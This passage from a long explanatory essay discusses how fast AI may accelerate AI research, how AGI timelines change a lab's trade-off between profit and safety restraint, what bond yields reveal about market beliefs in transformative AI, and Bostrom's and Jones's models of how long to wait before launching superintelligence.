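| METR | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research reads it | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |

So people who accepted the survey could still disagree about whether AI was adding 30% to the pace of progress or more than doubling it. The AI Futures Project later used METR's findings to estimate that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which is in the middle of that range but also rests partly on a guess.

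Measurements of what AI can do on its own have moved faster. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure for the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that quarter of the work took no time at all and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35.

AI also helps with the other 74%, so the true gain is probably larger. Still, the calculation shows why that 74% matters more than the 26%. The change at OpenAI was just as quick. Before June, its agents were still working fewer total hours than its researchers.

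The remaining work includes much of what people mean by research judgement. Anthropic tested this with 129 real cases in which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step. It showed models the work up to that point, asked what they would do next, and had another copy of Claude, which could see the outcome, choose the better step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The models improved, but these win rates overstate their judgement because every human choice in the test was a poor one. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

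Agents can already do very well when people set the problem and the scoring. Anthropic gave some of them an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But their method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. This is a small example of the problem with cheap experiments, since a lab still has to run the expensive test if a result holds only at small scale.

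Favaro and Clark reply that great insights are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. They may be right about the past decade, but people still have to choose what to try, and their attention is already scarce. Anthropic reports that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it and have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

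Drawing on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They think the newest systems are probably getting close.

### Planning for a wait of unknown length

The feedback model gives the time each doubling takes, but not the number of doublings between AGI and superintelligence, which nobody has a good way to estimate. If two are enough, r hardly matters, because the wait is ten months at r = 2 and 18 months at r = 0.5. If it takes five, the wait is 17 months at r = 2 and more than 15 years at r = 0.5. Somebody who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 can therefore reasonably expect superintelligence in 2029 or in the 2040s. A plan that works for only one of these dates depends on both r and the number of doublings,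 and nobody knows either.

Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it happens on computers, its results are easy to measure and the labs know it better than any other job. In that case, AI would already be improving AI by the time it could do everyone else's work, and superintelligence could follow AGI very closely or, in some fields, come first. Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but people at OpenAI were still choosing the research priorities and deciding which results to pursue, so AI research there was not yet fully automated.

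Better data from the labs could narrow the range for r before full automation. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI workers. Without such data, the clearest evidence would be the pace of the loop itself, and it would come late. In the worked example, the first doubling takes six months whatever r is, so only the second shows whether progress is speeding up. If r is 2, the second doubling ends in the tenth month, and the remaining eight take less than ten months more.

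## How the expected date changes the choice between profit and survival

A lab that expects AGI soon has a reason to hurry, but caution also costs it less, because it gives up some profit for only a few years. A simple calculation for a single owner shows how much less, and what could cancel the saving.

### One owner's calculation

In a simple model, a lab earns a profit of π a year and expects AGI in T years. Its owner can choose restraint, for example by testing models for longer before selling them or by moving staff from products to safety research. Restraint costs a fraction c of each year's profit until AGI arrives and raises the chance of surviving AGI by Δ. The owner values survival at V and discounts future money at a rate of ρ a year. The figures that follow are only an illustration, and real labs' accounts are more complicated.

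Money that the owner gives up now could have earned a return until AGI arrived, so early sacrifices cost more than late ones. With that interest included, restraint pays if

Δ·V > c·π·(e^(ρT) − 1)/ρ.

Suppose restraint costs a fifth of profit each year until AGI arrives, the discount rate is 5%, and the owner values survival at 20 years of profit. If AGI is two years away, the lost profit adds up to 0.42 years of profit, with interest. Restraint is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by at least 0.42 ÷ 20, or about 2 percentage points. If AGI is 20 years away, the lost profit adds up to 6.9 years of profit, and restraint has to raise the chance of survival by about 34 points.

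The same owner should therefore act very differently depending on whose forecast they believe. If Amodei's "year or two" is right, a safety measure that takes a fifth of profit until then needs to raise the chance of survival by only 1 or 2 points to be worthwhile. If the expert panel's median of 2050 is right, it needs to raise that chance by about 46 points. Beyond about 36 years, the required gain exceeds 100 points, so no safety measure could be worth that much profit.

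Most of the difference comes from paying for more years, and the rest from interest. The discount rate hardly matters when the wait is short. An owner who discounts at 10% would need 64 points instead of 34 if AGI were 20 years away, but still only 2.2 if it were two years away.

The value of V matters at any date. At a 5% discount rate, constant profit forever is worth 20 years of profit, so the example describes an owner who expects AGI to leave the business much as it is, which few people at the labs expect. If AGI multiplied profits by ten, the required gains would be a tenth as large, at 0.2 and 3.4 points.

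### What can weaken or reverse the result

So far Δ has been the same at every date, but safety work takes time, so two years of restraint will usually achieve less than 20 years would. The table compares the gain the owner needs with the gain restraint might produce under two invented assumptions, all in percentage points.

| Years until AGI | Gain required | Gain if safety work adds 1.5 points a year | Gain if it adds 2 points a year after a two-year start |
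|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 | 34 | 30 | 36 |
| 30 | 70 | 45 | 56 |

If safety work pays off steadily from the first day, restraint is worthwhile for any AGI date up to about 15 years away. If the work needs two years of hiring and preparation before it helps, restraint is worthwhile only when AGI is between about five and 22 years away. Most of the labs' own dates are less than five years away. Sarma and colleagues warn that governments face the same problem, because many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. They conclude that people should begin at once and prioritise whatever they can do quickly. For a lab, that favours measures such as tighter security or longer testing over a research programme that might take a decade.

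Safety work might also go faster close to AGI, when researchers have better AI to help them and can study systems more like the dangerous ones. In that case a year of restraint just before AGI would advance safety work more than a year of restraint now, and an owner might do well to save some restraint for later.

Restraint can also cost the owner part of the prize. Suppose a slower lab ends up with a smaller share of the market after AGI, and so loses a fraction s of V. It loses that fraction only if there is an "after", so the expected loss is s times the chance of surviving with restraint. Restraint now pays if

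Δ·V > c·π·(e^(ρT) − 1)/ρ + s·(chance of surviving)·V.

If the lab would lose a tenth of the prize and the chance of surviving is 90%, the required gain rises by 9 points. It goes from about 2 points to 11 if AGI is two years away, and from 34 to 43 if AGI is 20 years away.

The extra 9 points do not shrink as AGI gets nearer. They do not shrink with a bigger prize either, because the loss grows with the prize. An owner who expects enormous profits from AGI very soon can almost ignore the profit lost to restraint today, and should worry mainly about losing the lead. How much a slower lab would lose depends on its rivals.

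### Whose survival, and at what price

A shareholder's V covers only what the shareholder stands to gain. If the lab earns $20 billion a year, a V of 20 years of profit is $400 billion, or $50 for each of the roughly eight billion people whose lives are at stake. If society valued each life at even $10,000, V would be $80 trillion, or 4,000 years of the lab's profit. The required gain would then fall to about 0.01 points for AGI in two years and 0.17 points for AGI in 20. A safety measure that looks far too expensive to shareholders could therefore be well worth the money to everyone else, whatever the date.

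The fraction s also differs between them. A lab that loses its lead loses money, but a member of the public who survives AGI may not care which company built it. So a small V and a large s, the two considerations that most discourage restraint when AGI is near, apply mainly to the lab and its owners.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a numerical study of economic growth and extinction risk, supports the view that private choices produce too little safety. It concludes that society is investing far too little in AI safety and alignment research, even on fairly conservative assumptions. It also finds that the acceptable level of risk is extremely sensitive to humanity's risk aversion, which depends partly on how much better life gets as people become richer. If a tenfold rise in consumption makes people only slightly happier, they have little reason to risk their lives for it. Society also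 loses the good AI would have done during a delay, so a large V does not by itself show how long humanity should wait.

### Why near AGI should raise interest rates

An owner's discount rate depends partly on market interest rates, which should rise if many people believe AGI is near. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that this holds whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, because an extra dollar will mean little to them by then, and they have no use for savings if they expect to be dead. Fewer people then want to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

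The textbook form of the argument is the Ramsey rule, which gives the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) as

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here ρ is impatience alone, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises growth to at least 30% a year, which would give a real rate of at least 31%. Extinction risk works like extra impatience, so a 10% chance of extinction each year would add about ten percentage points to the real rate. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate a little, because people save in case things go badly.

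In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth, which supports the link at ordinary growth rates. But growth in those countries varied by only a few percentage points, so applying the pattern to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

Chow and colleagues also discuss cases in which the rule fails. If AI creates things that people badly want and cannot buy today, such as treatments that add decades to a life, money will still be valuable in a rich future, so people will want to save. If people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. In either case, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the related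 objection that "economic growth" is not really a single thing.

Chow and colleagues chose interest rates over share prices because the effect of AI on shares is unclear. Extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth would raise profits, but it would also raise the rate at which investors discount them.

### What the level of rates shows

In the Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what he would expect if investors shared the views common in San Francisco. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had offered two explanations for low rates in the original online version of the argument, from January 2023. Either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating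 how soon it would come.

A third explanation is that investors think it may well come, but are far from sure. The Ramsey rule can show how much difference this makes. Suppose growth will be 1% a year unless AI raises it to 30% from the tenth year onwards:

| Chance that investors give to 30% growth | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
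| 100% | 21.3% |

The yield stays low until investors are nearly certain of explosive growth. In a world of 30% growth, a bond's final payment would be worth almost nothing to its owner, who would already be rich, so a 20% chance of that world is much like a 20% chance of losing the money. Over 30 years, investors would need only about 0.7 points of extra yield to make up for that risk. In this example, Halperin's 2.75% is consistent with a 20% chance of explosive growth starting in ten years, but also with no chance at all, if rates would have been 2.75% anyway. The level of rates is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident AGI is near, but weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

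Rates have risen further since March. On 24 September the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2004. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) attributed this to fears of inflation and a very strong early report on the economy. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real rates, so higher expected inflation was not the main cause. Expectations of AGI could have contributed, but Halperin pointed out in March that technology companies' heavy borrowing for data centres was probably raising rates, which would happen even if no lender believed in AGI.

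*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines why the natural rate of interest has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. In the three-day windows around 26 AI release dates up to September 2025, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on the method. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it. AI could still be part of the explanation, because investors also learn about it on days when no lab releases a model. But the natural rate fell around the releases, whereas Chow and colleagues predict that rates would rise.

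### What happened around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is the fullest study of those movements, and Christensen and Rudebusch largely reuse its release dates. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Around the average release, yields on US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

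Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether 30 random dates would show a similar change. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real list. For bonds with maturities of 10 to 20 years, fewer than 1% of the random sets produced a change as extreme as the real one over the 15 trading days on either side of a release. Adjusting for the number of maturities tested raises that figure to about 4%. With 30 trading days on either side, it is 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

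The pattern is clearer for releases that made AGI look closer. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether a Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive moved earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and didn't change significantly around the 13 where it moved later. One release came only four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, but leaving out any single release date makes little difference to the result. The sample is small enough, though, that leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant.

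When an earlier version of the study, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No". That conclusion follows from the simplest model, in which a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth, or think extinction or limitless abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall this way, each release would have to have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points (1.47 points over all 30 releases), or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points (2.93 points in all).

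Both are hard to believe. The American economy has been growing by only 2–3% a year, so investors would have had to stop expecting about half of that growth during three years of rapid progress in AI. And their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome could have fallen by 2.93 percentage points only if it was at least that high before ChatGPT came out, when few investors were thinking about AI.

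Another test suggests that extreme outcomes cannot fully explain the changes in bond prices. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day are equally worthless if humanity goes extinct, so a change in the chance of extinction should move both prices by the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

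Other economists have proposed that good news about AI could lower yields through inequality, even while investors expect faster growth. If AI enriches people who own shares and threatens the wages of people who mostly hold safe bonds, the bondholders may save more because they expect to be poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca that models this. In his main case, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe a similar argument from Ricardo Caballero that doesn't require anyone to become poorer. In his argument, AI makes rich households richer, and because they save more of their wealth than other people do, their savings push rates down.

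Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer an explanation based on the government's finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises a lot while most spending hardly changes. By official estimates, when slower productivity growth reduces revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. Good news about AI therefore makes the government more likely to repay its debts, and its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall around AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern like this, which counts against the explanation but does not refute it. Kung and colleagues also warn that Congress might use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

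*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to the term premium, the extra return investors demand for tying up money for a long time. By that estimate, expected future interest rates fell only about half as much as long-term yields did.

The best evidence for separating these explanations may come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones. If faster growth made government debt safer, both kinds of release should lower yields. The difference makes more sense if closed models concentrate the gains among a few shareholders and open ones spread them more widely. One study of such a short period isn't enough to establish this.

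Investors seem to treat new AI models as news about the whole economy, since releases move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI. But if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields are not a reliable sign that investors expect AGI late, so a lab's owner cannot use them to determine T.

### Planning for an early date or for several

An owner who doesn't know T could plan for the earliest plausible date. The usual argument, which Sarma and colleagues set out for governments, is that being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous systems could go into use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the early planners will have paid too soon for trained staff and ways to test and monitor AI, but these would be useful anyway.

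However, money spent preparing for early AGI is not available for present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and block defensive uses of AI. It can also deter people from pursuing inventions, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody can count it. The argument that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early also has no clear limit, since a terrible enough outcome could justify almost any amount of precaution.

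Planning for AGI to arrive early may help make it happen. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies adopted it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early forecast for AGI can similarly attract money and talent that speed up the work.

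Sarma and colleagues propose choosing actions that do reasonably well under several dates. The owner from the first example can show what this means. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be two years away or 20, and restraint would raise the chance of survival by 10 points if it were in force when AGI arrived. The table gives the net gain from three plans, in years of present profit:

| Plan | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 20 years | Average |
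|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint until AGI arrives | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Restraint for two years, then stop if AGI has not come | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Restraint for two years does best on average because it is in place if AGI arrives early but doesn't commit the owner to 20 years of lower profit. If the chance of AGI in two years were below about 21%, though, the owner would do better with no restraint. This threshold gives the argument for precaution a limit it lacked, at least for an owner who can put numbers on the danger. Society's threshold would be far lower because its V is much larger.

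Stopping is harder than the example suggests, because AGI might arrive in the third year, just after the owner has relaxed. A real plan needs evidence for deciding whether to continue, and Sarma and colleagues suggest using different evidence for different decisions. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, provided governments have already built the means to deliver it. Support for research should stay steady regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive.

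They also name developments that should make people abandon plans based on a late date, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's nearest equivalent figure rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026, so an owner who reviewed the plan once a year could easily have missed most of the change.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that such thresholds should trigger action automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. People argue about what a result means, and a lab that would lose money by acting on it has a reason to keep arguing.

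## How long it would be worth waiting

Caution lowers a lab owner's profit. It also takes time, and somebody who mainly wants to stay alive may die before superintelligence can help. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out how long such a person should be willing to wait. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience. The 2026 paper counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

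He argues that life without superintelligence is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence that shared human goals would find cures for most of what kills them. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest case, humanity can launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

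(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version of the threshold is

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

m0 is the yearly hazard rate of death before superintelligence and m1 is the rate after a successful launch, while q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. In the example, m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400, and q0 equals q1. The fraction is the value of the life people already have divided by the value of the life they might gain. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%.

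The 97% threshold depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. If only one person in 100 received the treatments that make 1,400 years possible, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the threshold would be 25%. Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the threshold to 44%, because the 1,400 years then count for about 33 and the 40 years for about 18.

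In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it could be "highly misleading" to call a 97% risk acceptable, because the simple model leaves out so much, including people's dislike of gambling with their lives. He points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the flip leaves life expectancy unchanged.

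### When waiting stops paying

Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe, p, falls at a rate of k a year, and people die at a rate of m a year. A short wait reduces the risk at a rate of k·p. It also costs some people their lives, at a rate of m, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of living through a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile while

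k·p > m·(1 − p),

so it stops paying when the risk has fallen to about m/(k + m). (Bostrom's exact formula also counts the ordinary years that people live while they wait, which makes little difference here.)

Take a death rate of 2.5%, a starting risk of 30% and a k of 20%. Waiting stops paying at

0.025 ÷ (0.20 + 0.025) ≈ 11%,

and the risk takes about five years to fall that far. If k is 100%, which means that the risk falls by 63% each year, people should wait until it reaches 2.4%, but that takes only 2.5 years. If k is 2%, waiting stops paying at 56%. The risk is already lower than that, so they should launch at once.

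It is therefore worth waiting longest when research progresses at a moderate rate. If research is fast, there is soon little to gain from waiting longer, and if it is very slow, it improves too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. With these figures, no rate of progress justifies waiting much more than five years, and a rate below about 6% a year doesn't justify waiting at all.

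This implies, uncomfortably, that a world that neglects safety research should accept more danger. The remedy is to speed up the research. Doubling k from 20% to 40% would cut the risk at launch from 11% to 6% and shorten the wait from five years to four.

Bostrom calculates the best wait for a wide range of cases. These are some of them, without discounting:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
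|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31 years is a correction of the 14.3 years in Bostrom's table. A reader who rebuilt the model found that the formula gives 31.4.

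The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. For someone with ten years left, m is about 10%, and in the five-year example waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 33%, so that person should want a launch today. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost seven years, until the risk is below 8%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. A society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch earlier than one that weighs everybody equally.

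He considers the opposing argument that nobody gains much from living past 70 or so. He thinks people believe this mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

### Impatience and better lives

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how much better life would be afterwards. Here is the five-year example again, worked out with Bostrom's full formulas:

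| Quality of life after a successful launch | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 5.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Twice as good | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Ten times as good | 5.0 years | 1.9 years |
| Better without limit | 5.0 years | 1.6 years |

If superintelligence only lengthens life, most of its benefits are centuries away. An impatient person cares little about them and so has less reason to hurry. If it also makes every year much better, the same person wants the better years to start soon. But even an unlimited improvement does not justify launching immediately in this example, because people can enjoy it only if they survive the launch.

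Risk aversion lengthens the best wait, but not by much at the levels Bostrom takes from health economics. If launching superintelligence today carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, the risk falls by 10% a year, the discount rate is 3% and life is twice as good afterwards, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk at launch would then still be 21%. Most of Bostrom's waits are short partly because launching at risks of this size counts as worthwhile in his calculations.

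### Fast to AGI, then a pause

So far k has been constant, and the launch could happen at any time. Bostrom's later models split the wait into the years before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between its first appearance and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers could test the actual system and use its help. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems.

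He assumes, for illustration, that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the following year. These 16 months cut the risk by almost half. In one version, the next five years cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. It makes sense to pause long enough to get the early gains, but not much longer.

The length of the best pause depends on how soon AGI arrives. The next table comes from a version in which risk falls by 10% a year before AGI, and again at that rate after the first 16 months of the pause:

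| Years until AGI | Best pause if launching today would carry a 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 4 months | 4 months |

If AGI arrives early, there is less time for safety research beforehand, so the pause afterwards should be longer. If the labs' leaders are right about when AGI will arrive and the risk today is about 50%, the best pause would be between one and four years.

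Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the time before AGI too. In many cases, it is best to reach AGI as fast as possible and then pause ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", as he puts it), because a year of safety research achieves more once the system exists.

The two halves of that advice depend on each other. Suppose the risk today is 50%, AGI is normally five years away, and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Using Bostrom's assumptions about the pause, but without discounting, a person with the average death rate has these chances of living to see a successful launch:

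| | With a 16-month pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI at once | 72% | 50% |
| AGI in five years | 68% | 54% |

Hurrying gains about four percentage points if the pause happens and loses about four if it doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a pause is above about 55%. Bostrom notes that the leading lab is at most a few months ahead, so whether any lab could pause for 16 months depends on its rivals.

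The best pause would be longer if medicine sharply reduced death rates before the launch. In the version where AGI already exists, risk is 50%, and safety progress slows to 5% a year after the first 16 months, it rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. Critics in the online discussion complained that Bostrom models AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical progress is. The complaint is fair, since a good chance of medical progress would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but thought it had been slow so far. The best pause would be shorter if AI just short of AGI made the world more dangerous, through new weapons or war.

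### When the prize is wealth

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on longer life. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a different benefit, faster economic growth. In his simple model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society has to choose how many years to use it.

Another year of using the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The gain is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. So society should start using the AI, and stop when growth has made people rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

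How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
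| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With a γ of 1, the society in Jones's model accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with a γ of 2 it stops using the AI after less than five years. The yearly risk of extinction matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the AI is worth using only while a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never start using the AI, whichever γ is right. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

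When γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how much extra consumption can improve life. With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is today. A society offered a single gamble for infinite consumption should therefore refuse it if the chance of extinction is above one in seven.

Longer life is the exception, because a second lifetime may be worth as much as the first, while a second fortune adds little for someone who already has plenty. Jones finds that if AI reduces death rates, large risks can be worth taking even at a high γ. His conclusions are therefore compatible with Bostrom's, and the main question between them is whether superintelligence would greatly lengthen life or mostly make people richer. If it could not cure ageing, a possibility Genewein and colleagues raise, Bostrom's 33% would be a better guide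 than his 97%, before accounting for discounting or dislike of risk.

Jones's model assumes no growth unless the AI is used. Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds ordinary growth without AI, which weakens the case for taking high risks, because people who wait get richer anyway. In August 2025 he reported an error in his calculations of the best pause. The corrected version showed that some pause was worthwhile in cases where the original had not.

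Society can also spend money to reduce the risk while development continues. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the value of roughly $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. He also compares the danger with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

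His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction within ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national output every year. Across a wide range of other assumptions, the best level averages above 8%. Spending at least 1%, or about $850 per American each year, is worthwhile in most cases. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. None of these figures includes the benefit to future generations.

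The parameter k links this result to the question of how long to wait. If the money speeds up safety research, people can launch sooner and more safely, so the models imply an early launch together with heavy spending on safety.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom was once best known for stressing that a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. In a 2003 paper, he showed that very long delays could be justified if they made humanity's survival more likely.

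The rule for waiting shows why. If the aim is for humanity to survive, m is no longer the rate at which individuals die. It becomes the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity while it waits, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure. With a starting risk of 30%, the best waits become:

| Yearly rate at which risk falls (k) | Wait that is best for people alive today | Wait that is best for humanity's survival |
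|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 20 years |
| 2% | None | 92 years |

The two views are closest when safety research is fast and furthest apart when it is slow. If safety research progresses at 2% a year, someone who counts only living people should launch today, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until almost everyone now alive has died.

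If future people count, their lives can far outweigh those lost by waiting. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. About 62 million people die each year, so on that estimate even a tiny reduction in risk would justify a year's delay. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on such reasoning, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think governments don't need it anyway, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of today's citizens, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

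People can also care about future generations without caring only about them. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table calculated how much longer people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy would wait eight months and could expect to live 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table, the same sacrifice lengthened the wait by at least four years. Even a fairly weak concern for future people would therefore turn most of the immediate launches in his table into waits of several years.

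### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

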